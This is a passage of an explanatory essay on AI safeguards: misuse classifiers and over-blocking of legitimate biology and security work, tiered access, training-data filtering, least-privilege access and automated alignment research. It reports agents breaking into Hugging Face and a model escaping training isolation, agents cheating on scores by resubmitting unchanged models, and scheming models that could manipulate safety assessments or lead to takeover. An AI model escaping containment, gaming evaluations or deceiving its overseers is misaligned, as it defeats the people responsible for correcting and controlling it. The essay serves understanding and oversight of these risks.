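A low overall rate can also hide a heavy burden on a few people. If all 10,000 false alarms fell on 100,000 requests from working biologists, a tenth of those requests would fail, although the overall rate would still be 0.1%.

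A review at Anthropic shows how hard flags are to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an internal setting had switched off the biological-weapons filters on about 133 million chats with contractors, along with the logging of what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the affected chats, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from safety tests. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Many of the flags may have been right about the content, since testers write dangerous requests on purpose, but the reviewers still had to find out who had sent each one and why.

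### One model with different safeguards

A developer that knows who its users are doesn't have to apply the same rules to all of them. In June 2026 Anthropic released a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing one). Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

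Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, which makes it less likely that a harmful one will. The margin was much larger than for any earlier model, but in Anthropic's early data the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. After outside researchers reported a way around some of the safeguards, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier, which it acknowledged flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

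Rules that depend on the user also require the developer to know who the user is. Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

OpenAI similarly limited access when it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Only a small group of testers got the model's full cybersecurity abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

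Anthropic has since extended access and relaxed some of its restrictions. In October it divided its programme for security professionals into three tiers, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Applicants choose the tier that suits their work, and every tier includes Anthropic's most capable models. Interact Software's *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026) explains that one tier, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Interact makes internal websites for companies, so the programme now includes companies that don't operate critical infrastructure.

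Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that users gained a good deal of access with no loss of safety. But a developer can count the requests it blocks far more easily than the misuse it fails to block, so outsiders have better grounds for believing that blocks fell than that the safeguards are as robust.

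Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives one measure of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The gap reflects tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The loss is tiny when averaged over many sciences, but it could be nearly total for a virologist.

Vetted users can find many software vulnerabilities with the unrestricted version. Some members of an earlier pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). They counted these themselves, and Anthropic has not published how severe the flaws were or how many have been repaired. Attackers can still exploit flaws that defenders have found but not repaired, and Anthropic expects checking the findings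 to become the bottleneck.

### What happens to a flagged request

A flag doesn't have to end in a refusal. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains the procedure for Claude Opus 5.5, which is widely available:

| Reason for the flag | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Higher-risk cybersecurity | An answer from Opus 4.8 |
| Biology that could serve good or harmful ends | An answer from Opus 5 |
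| Certain work on building leading language models | An answer from Opus 5 |
| Extracting the model's private reasoning | No answer |

By default, the user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead and they can edit the request. They can also report a mistake, or apply for one of the verification programmes if they do legitimate security or biology work.

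This arrangement works well when most of the classifier's alarms are false. An innocent user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so the developer can use a larger safety margin. It is safe only if the weaker model can't do the harm in question, which the developer judges from the capability tests described earlier. The weaker model also has its own safeguards and may refuse too.

Some of the inconvenience remains. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a switch. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, and says that charging for them disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Developers who connect to the model directly have to set up the switching themselves.

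### Why biology resists a clean line

Many requests in biology are dual-use, meaning the same knowledge could be used to help or to harm. Making some vaccines requires growing a dangerous virus. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports roughly 35 separate research efforts on the company's own service, found in 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It describes most of them as ordinary civilian science and says some had notable dual-use potential. A CNN story carried by Scripps News went further and described all 35 as potentially concerning.

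Anthropic also described five cases in detail. All involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It banned the accounts, which had bypassed its regional restrictions. The classifiers treated the five cases very differently.

In the first case, they blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily or escape the immune system. Such research can lead to better vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, though the work would have taken place at a military research institute.

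The second case concerned how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest ones, which gave mostly clerical help. Anthropic considers this a success for the safeguards, which is reasonable because the project went ahead with much less help than a leading model could have provided.

In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene. But knowing which gene makes a virus dangerous is just as useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that gene's effect.

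The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, which can be starting points for painkillers or for poisons. The classifiers did not block most of the work. Anthropic had intended this, because it designed the classifiers to keep beginners from making known biological weapons, and these researchers were experts working on new substances.

Moving the classifier's boundary would not have solved the problem, because a stricter setting would have blocked the toxin research along with a great deal of legitimate drug development, and a more lenient one might have allowed the chikungunya work. A dangerous project often differs from a legitimate one in its purpose, which the text of a request may not reveal. Anthropic concludes that in such areas a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes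 for trusted users.

The argument against relying on classifiers alone is convincing, but the cases also point to weaknesses in vetting users. Some of the researchers worked on state programmes at credible institutions, so checking their credentials might not have excluded them. Researchers may also not know what their work is for, as Anthropic acknowledges. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Vetting can establish who someone is and where they work, which is useful but inconclusive evidence of their purpose.

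One company's restrictions are also less effective if users can switch to another company's model. In the first case, a service used by the researchers redirected sensitive requests to a competitor's model. When users can switch, a single developer's safeguards mostly delay harm, unless its model is well ahead or its competitors adopt similar safeguards.

Refusal training had mixed results against the other kinds of misuse in the report. Claude refused explicit requests from Iranian security units to profile people and write propaganda. It did not refuse many of their requests for surveillance software, and programming work often looks much the same whatever the program is for.

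Only one of the misuse cases, an attempt at distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of the period covered, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic detected.

### Researchers' complaints and the developers' replies

Fable 5's launch brought a quick backlash from AI researchers, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported. Anthropic had promoted the model for drug discovery while sending biology and chemistry questions to an older model. Security specialists had similar grounds for complaint, since Anthropic told users of Fable 5 and 5.1 to expect "high fallback rates" even on routine cybersecurity tasks.

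Anthropic accepted that the complaints were fair but defended its decision to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers and others with no interest in biology. The company knew that the broad block would frustrate legitimate users, but judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. This reasoning is sound if the block is temporary, but a permanent one would deny help with biology to the people who could do the most good with the model in medicine, for the sake of everyone else's access.

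In August, Anthropic made its first revision to the classifier, rewriting the rules with advice from experts and retraining it. This reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The change mainly helped doctors and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Fable still switched to the weaker model for questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

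For professionals, Anthropic offers its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved organisations access to its strongest models with looser biology safeguards. This addresses a pharmaceutical company's main complaint. It may help a student or an independent scientist less, since it verifies organisations.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, biosecurity specialist David Stiefel says he thinks the September cases prove that people will try to misuse these models, but that dual-use risk is no reason to stop the research. He considers the risks described manageable because companies and governments are investing in safeguards and monitoring.

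Monitoring can also be a problem for researchers, who may have to protect patients' records or unpublished results. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days by default, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Customers objected, and Anthropic is now developing a system that would run the same automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, security customers who already have a zero-retention agreement can keep it for Mythos 5.2 if they qualify.

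## Removing dangerous knowledge and withholding tools

Refusals, classifiers and tiered access leave a dangerous ability in the model and try to control who benefits from it. A developer can also limit what the model is able to do, regardless of its goals or its users' requests, by keeping dangerous knowledge out of it or by withholding tools, network access and permissions. These limits work against both misuse and misalignment. A model that lacks the knowledge to grow a pathogen can't teach a terrorist to do it or use that knowledge in a plan of its own. But these limits can also stop the model from doing legitimate work.

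### Three ways to remove knowledge

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict a huge collection of text. Data filtering removes dangerous text from the collection before training. Knowledge localisation lets the model learn from the dangerous text but is meant to confine what it learns to one part of the network, which the developer can then delete. Unlearning takes a model that already has the dangerous knowledge and trains it to lose that knowledge.

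Unlearning is convenient because the developer doesn't have to train a new model from scratch. Some methods train the model to predict dangerous text badly, and others disrupt the internal activity that represents the dangerous subject. Neither approach has proved durable. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite a series of studies in which the knowledge came back after a few more training steps on the subject, each a small adjustment of the model's parameters. They argue that models aren't organised in a way that lets anyone remove a single ability cleanly.

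One localisation method is gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. When the model trains on text that the developer has labelled as dangerous, that text changes only a chosen set of parameters. In principle, the model then also stores what it learns from similar unlabelled text in those parameters, so missing a few documents should matter less than it does with filtering. A developer could also give vetted virologists the complete model and everyone else a version with those parameters deleted, whereas filtering would require two training runs. Both advantages depend on the dangerous knowledge staying in the chosen parameters, because any that spreads to the rest of the network will survive the deletion.

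### What filtering removes

In *Deep Ignorance*, first released in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models to test whether filtering the training data could keep out knowledge relevant to biological weapons. As a fairly harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test about biological processes and laboratory techniques with both good and harmful uses.

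A program searched every document for terms from a list. The strict filter removed any document that contained two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and removed 4.96% of all documents in that stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

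The researchers trained their models only far enough to reach about 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one on the multiple-choice questions, and no better than chance on a version that didn't show the answers side by side. They showed no apparent net loss of ability outside biology.

The strict filter was deliberately broad, so it probably removed many harmless documents about biology. If one document in a thousand was dangerous, at least 98 of every 100 documents it removed were harmless.

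At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, had a classifier score each document for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on a test of such knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the share of the model's advantage over guessing that survived was

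(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter removed about a third of the measured dangerous knowledge without significantly lowering scores on any test of harmless abilities. More aggressive filtering caused losses mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology.

This result is modest. The unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with, so the test is weak evidence of how much the same filter would remove from a leading model. Both studies also trained the filtered and unfiltered models on equal amounts of text, so neither measured how much performance a model would lose by training on less text.

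In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, was the best classifier of artificial documents. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than a model trained with no filter. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike the real ones. If so, a developer can't choose a filter by its test scores alone, and has to train models on the filtered data to find out how well the filter works.

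That is expensive, which helps explain why there is so little public evidence. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that most academic and nonprofit groups can't afford such research. AI companies can, but she said they reveal little about their training data because of competition and copyright concerns.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents is imprecise. GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, but it learned some basic French because a few of the documents contained a French sentence or two. A document filter has to either keep those sentences or discard the English around them.

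Rathi and Radford instead filtered tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. In one version, they hid the unwanted tokens from the model. In another, they left them in as context but didn't train the model to predict them.

The researchers couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents did. When they hid medical tokens from their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, it predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect grew as model size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

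The figure of 7,000 may overstate how well the method works in practice, because filtering directly interferes with predicting text. But the method also did well on other tests. Token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology. When they answered common health questions, an AI judge rated their answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's.

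Leading models are far larger than any of these, and it isn't clear that the trend continues at their size. Rathi and Radford point out that an efficient learner may need only a few missed passages to pick up the dangerous knowledge. A developer can make the filter stricter, but it will then remove more harmless text too.

### How much retraining restores

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on text about the missing subject to see how quickly the knowledge would return. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps of such retraining. The filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens of text. Rathi and Radford report that token filtering was ten times as resistant to retraining as a leading unlearning method. Chen and colleagues didn't test retraining.

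*Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when the dangerous subject comes up. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, so a company that adapted such a model for customer service could accidentally remove the safeguard. The same retraining didn't change the filtered models' scores, because there was little hidden knowledge to bring back.

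O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is still not very many. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the 550 billion that their models originally trained on, and someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power. WMDP's fairly harmless datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But researchers don't have a good understanding of how much expert effort it would take to assemble truly dangerous text, or how well a model would learn from it. Filtering probably protects an open-weight model much better against casual misusers than against well-funded ones.

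### What a filtered model can still do, and what it can't

A model can use facts it never learned if someone puts them in its prompt or it finds them with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial after reading the summary of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented them from doing so, although no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied facts.

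The test was easy in one respect, because the model was given the right summary. Someone planning an attack would need to find many such facts and work out how they fit together, and a model with no background in the subject should be worse at helping with that. How much worse is an open question, and it matters because most useful agents can search the web.

Vaccine developers and doctors need some of the same knowledge as an attacker. An AI developer can relax a classifier for vetted users but not a training-data filter, because the filtered model never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use such material when it's in the prompt. This is a weakness, but it also means vetted users could supply the missing papers themselves. That helps less when a scientist wants the model to suggest something that isn't in the papers.

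Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Earlier studies removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from the training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to provoke into bad behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. Rathi and Radford found that, for medicine, their token-filtered models responded better to refusal training than the unfiltered model did, even though one might expect a model that is ignorant of a subject to have trouble recognising which questions to refuse.

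Chen and colleagues suggest using filters against misalignment too, by removing research papers that describe how an AI system might scheme, cheat or sabotage its work. They hope this would make a model less able and less inclined to behave this way. If the distinction between facts and behaviour is right, filtering is more likely to reduce the ability than the inclination. The model would also know less about the problems that safety researchers might want its help with.

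### The least access a task requires

A model that can only return text to a careful reader can't delete a database or send money. Withholding access is a form of what Carlsmith calls option control. A major advantage is that the developer doesn't have to know the model's goals.

Carlsmith points out that the need for useful work restricts this approach. An agent must have whatever abilities and access to the world its task involves. A developer can take away everything above that minimum and lose little or no usefulness, but anything below it costs the task itself. Some invented examples show how the minimum rises:

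| Task | Least access it needs | Harm still possible with that access |
|---|---|---|
| Proofread a report | The text of the report | A misleading edit |
| Repair one program | The program's files and an isolated computer for testing | A hidden flaw in the program |
| Keep a company's servers running overnight | Administrator rights on the company's network | Deleted data or a long outage |
| Carry out a month-long research project | The web, a computing budget and permission to install software | Attacks on outside systems |

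The minimum access an agent needs also becomes harder to identify as tasks get longer. Before a short repair, a developer can list the files the agent will need. Nobody can do that for a month of research, because the agent may not know until the third week which data it needs. The developer then has to grant broad access at the start or have the agent request access as it works. If a person takes three minutes to consider each request, five requests take 15 minutes but a thousand take 50 hours, and the reviewer is unlikely to be paying much attention by the end.

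So this method protects best on narrow tasks, and less as tasks grow longer and more open-ended. It's still worth using on larger tasks, since even an agent that runs the servers doesn't need access to payroll data. But the permissions an agent does need may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and to prevent that the developer has to rely on the model's motives and other safeguards.

### Training without the live internet

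The minimum access a model needs can be hard to determine even when the model is only in training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reduced its models' connections to the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company kept some connections for recording measurements, logging and authentication, and that its own tests later found weaknesses in almost all of these services. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer quoted in UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) explained that training runs need many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly change the environments. The engineer still considers the problem tractable, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

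On 20 September a model in training got onto the internet despite the restrictions. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, strengthened their isolation and resumed on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and other outlets reported. The models now train without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI hasn't explained what those safeguards would be.

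Instead of the live internet, the models use a large stored copy of web material, which OpenAI calls an offline world. OpenAI had built it before the September incident, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Agents keep their browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, so they can still practise searching and using applications. This is a good example of looking for the minimum access a model needs, since it can learn to browse using stored pages. OpenAI says that live access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", which implies that some evaluation is worse without it.

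The known downsides are mostly unquantified. The pause stopped training for 11 days, but it did not necessarily set progress back by 11 days, because researchers could do other work in the meantime. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It was published in August, so it describes the earlier measures and not the September pause. It also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity, but gives no figure for isolation. OpenAI has since set aside "substantial compute" to test its defences continuously, but that statement does not include an amount.

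UNN notes that nobody yet knows how well training on stored pages compares with training on the open internet. A stored page can't take a booking or change its prices, so OpenAI has to simulate anything that depends on a live reply, and a model might learn habits that work only in the simulation. Someone could find out by training two otherwise similar models, one with live access and one without, and comparing them on real websites, but that would mean taking the risk OpenAI is trying to avoid.

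A stricter measure would be to disconnect the data centres. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks research teams would then have to work inside the data centres, wherever those are. He doubts the added security would justify so much overhead for a company that did this alone.

The offline rule covers training, while many of the finished models are meant for the live internet. Engadget mentions Dots, OpenAI's agents that browse and use apps on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* gives a good reason to be stricter before release: models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. But a browsing agent is of little use without a live connection, so its developer eventually has to provide one. Good behaviour in the stored copy is only indirect evidence of how the agent will behave on real websites, especially if it can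 tell the two apart.

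## Using AI systems to do safety research

Filters and restricted access prevent harm by limiting what a model can do. Another plan is to prevent a catastrophe by getting more useful work out of models, with each generation of AI systems helping researchers make the next one safe.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute describe a version of the plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. AI agents write code, run experiments and look for faults in the next generation of agents. People and agents then combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation isn't scheming. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys that generation, which then helps study its own successor. People delegate more of the research with each generation.

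| Step | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Choose the first research agents | They aren't scheming |
| Study how to align the next generation | People and agents can find a solution, and people can recognise one |
| Combine the results into a safety assessment | The estimated risk is low, and the estimate is accurate |
| Deploy the next generation | It isn't so much more capable that the earlier research no longer applies |
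| Hand over main responsibility | Agents do better than people at every task that matters for alignment |

Small risks add up over the chain. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

The main reason for trying anyway, which Carlsmith gives in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that AI labour may greatly speed up the research that makes AI more capable. Safety research will probably fall behind if it still has to wait for people, who are slow and few. His target is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a system that safely does every kind of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. This is easier than aligning a superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build this system,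 and its help would probably get them there sooner. They could also keep checking its work.

### Research with a score to improve

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) at Anthropic gave AI agents ten known faults to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, and write it up before seeing how it performed. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent would train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes and send it to a separate program for scoring.

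The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, as with the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong training. A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean across three to five tests of the same fault. Closing 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third gives an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't score well without improving on every test. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

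For all ten faults, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also appeared in nearly all of a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents had only one test to improve, the results didn't generalise, so the variety of tests seems to matter. However, in two sycophancy runs with the full set-up, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

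For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. In a second comparison, which is more informative about whether agents need human direction, thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own.

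The researchers also tried something closer to the full plan, in which a model helps align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The comparison favours Sonnet 5 because it was optimising for the same automated audit that produced the score.

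The agents cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. They also note that the approach can be used only on faults that someone has built a test for. Some faults may appear only when an agent works for days. Experiments on those faults would take much longer, so safety research could fall behind capabilities research, which gets feedback more easily.

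### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving an unfamiliar kind of data.

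Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, a separate budget for experiments, and web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. One paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

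Poor judgment was the bigger problem. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents rejected their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the negative results as findings. They also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later identified, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. In response, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, but kept the flawed research design. It is unclear how good the AI reviewers were, since a reviewer that rejected every paper would have been right both times.

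Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents gave up attractive claims that their results didn't support. An agent can therefore do bad research even when it reports its results honestly.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approach to the question. When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same faults. They plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

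Agents with these strengths and weaknesses could still help. A commenter on Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) suggested that systems able to complete week-long machine-learning tasks, but not to come up with interesting ideas, might speed up safety work by 5 to 10 times. Another commenter replied that such tasks would have to make up more than 90% of the work for this to hold. If agents did a share *s* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the speed-up would be 1/(1 − *s*), so agents would have to do 80% of the work for a fivefold speed-up and 90% for a tenfold one. Time spent explaining the tasks and checking the results would raise these shares. The commenters disagreed about whether routine experiments make up that much of the work of solving alignment.

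### How honest research could give false confidence

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers AI agents that make mistakes but don't sabotage the research. If researchers know they have failed to find a way to align the next model, they can stop. The institute's researchers worry that the work could instead look convincing but contain a serious error, leading a developer to confidently deploy a misaligned model.

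They expect such errors in tasks that are both fuzzy and hard to supervise. Proving a theorem is crisp, because experts can agree on whether a proof is correct. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, because exact criteria are hard to write down, but people do it easily. Judging from a laboratory experiment how a model would act with real power is also fuzzy, and people's judgment may be systematically wrong. Nobody can safely test that behaviour directly, so researchers rely on honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and analysis of a model's internals, and then judge how relevant the results are.

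Combining the evidence is another such task. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that the next model is a schemer. Ten studies then give favourable results, each twice as likely if the model isn't a schemer as if it is. If the studies are independent, the odds of scheming fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 4,096, a probability of about 0.02%. But if all ten depend on one doubtful assumption, they may together provide only as much evidence as one study, in which case the odds fall only to 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%. Treating the studies as independent could therefore understate the probability of scheming by a factor of more than 400, even if each study is correct on its own terms.

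Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share parameters and training, and their research can become narrow. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The set-up may partly explain this, since the agents read the same literature survey and each other's results.

Training can also remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the rest. Suppose agents write 1,000 papers, of which 100 have an obvious flaw and another 100 have a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws and 20% of the subtle ones, so they reject 110 papers and pass 90 flawed ones. The developer trains the agents on these verdicts, and in the next batch only 10 papers have an obvious flaw, but 100 still have a subtle one. Reviewers now reject 29 papers and pass 81 flawed ones. Rejections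 have fallen by about three-quarters, which looks like progress, but the number of flawed papers that pass has fallen by only a tenth.

Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. The institute's researchers imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test" when it writes a test for scheming, which could alert the model taking the test. Agents might eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow. They could also produce research so quickly that reviewers feel pressure to hurry.

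Science usually recovers from bad judgment through further experiments. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. The mistake did little damage in the meantime. If a safety assessment is wrong, however, the error could come to light through an AI takeover, after which nobody would be able to correct it.

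The argument doesn't establish how often these errors would occur. The institute's researchers acknowledge that safety research done by people has some of the same weaknesses, but they give good reasons to expect automated work to be harder to check. A review method that works for human papers may therefore not work for papers by agents.

They see two possible remedies, both incomplete. Developers could train agents on tasks people can check, such as predicting the results of honesty tests, and hope the skill carries over to designing tests that detect dishonesty. But developers can't measure whether it does unless they can already judge the harder task. They could also use scalable oversight methods such as debate, but existing versions have no good way to combine uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason. One suggestion is to have agents periodically condense a large body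 of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. Another agent would test the condensed version by using it to predict the conclusions of the original research.

### Reasons for more optimism

Carlsmith thinks the prospects depend heavily on the kind of research. In some research, the goal is to improve a number, as it was for Chen and colleagues' agents. In what he calls normal science, such as biology or physics, researchers interpret an experiment and then test their interpretation with another experiment. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, they have no such test when they need it and can only think and argue. People have a good record of evaluating normal science but a much weaker record of evaluating conceptual research.

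A lot of alignment research is normal science. In some respects it's easier than biology, because researchers can run a model repeatedly, look inside it, and get results quickly. Biologists and other scientists will also want to automate their work, so companies have a commercial reason to solve many of the same evaluation problems.

Safety also needs conceptual research, including the final judgment about whether the evidence is good enough. Carlsmith is hopeful mainly because automated experiments could make people better at evaluating this research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and find out which kinds of AI assistance help people spot them. They could also train a model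 on easy problems, test it on moderately hard ones that people can still check, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems people can't check.

He doesn't think this is circular. Building a system that can do physics doesn't require its makers to do much physics first, and the same may be true of conceptual alignment research. But the approach assumes the model isn't manipulating the tests, as a schemer might.

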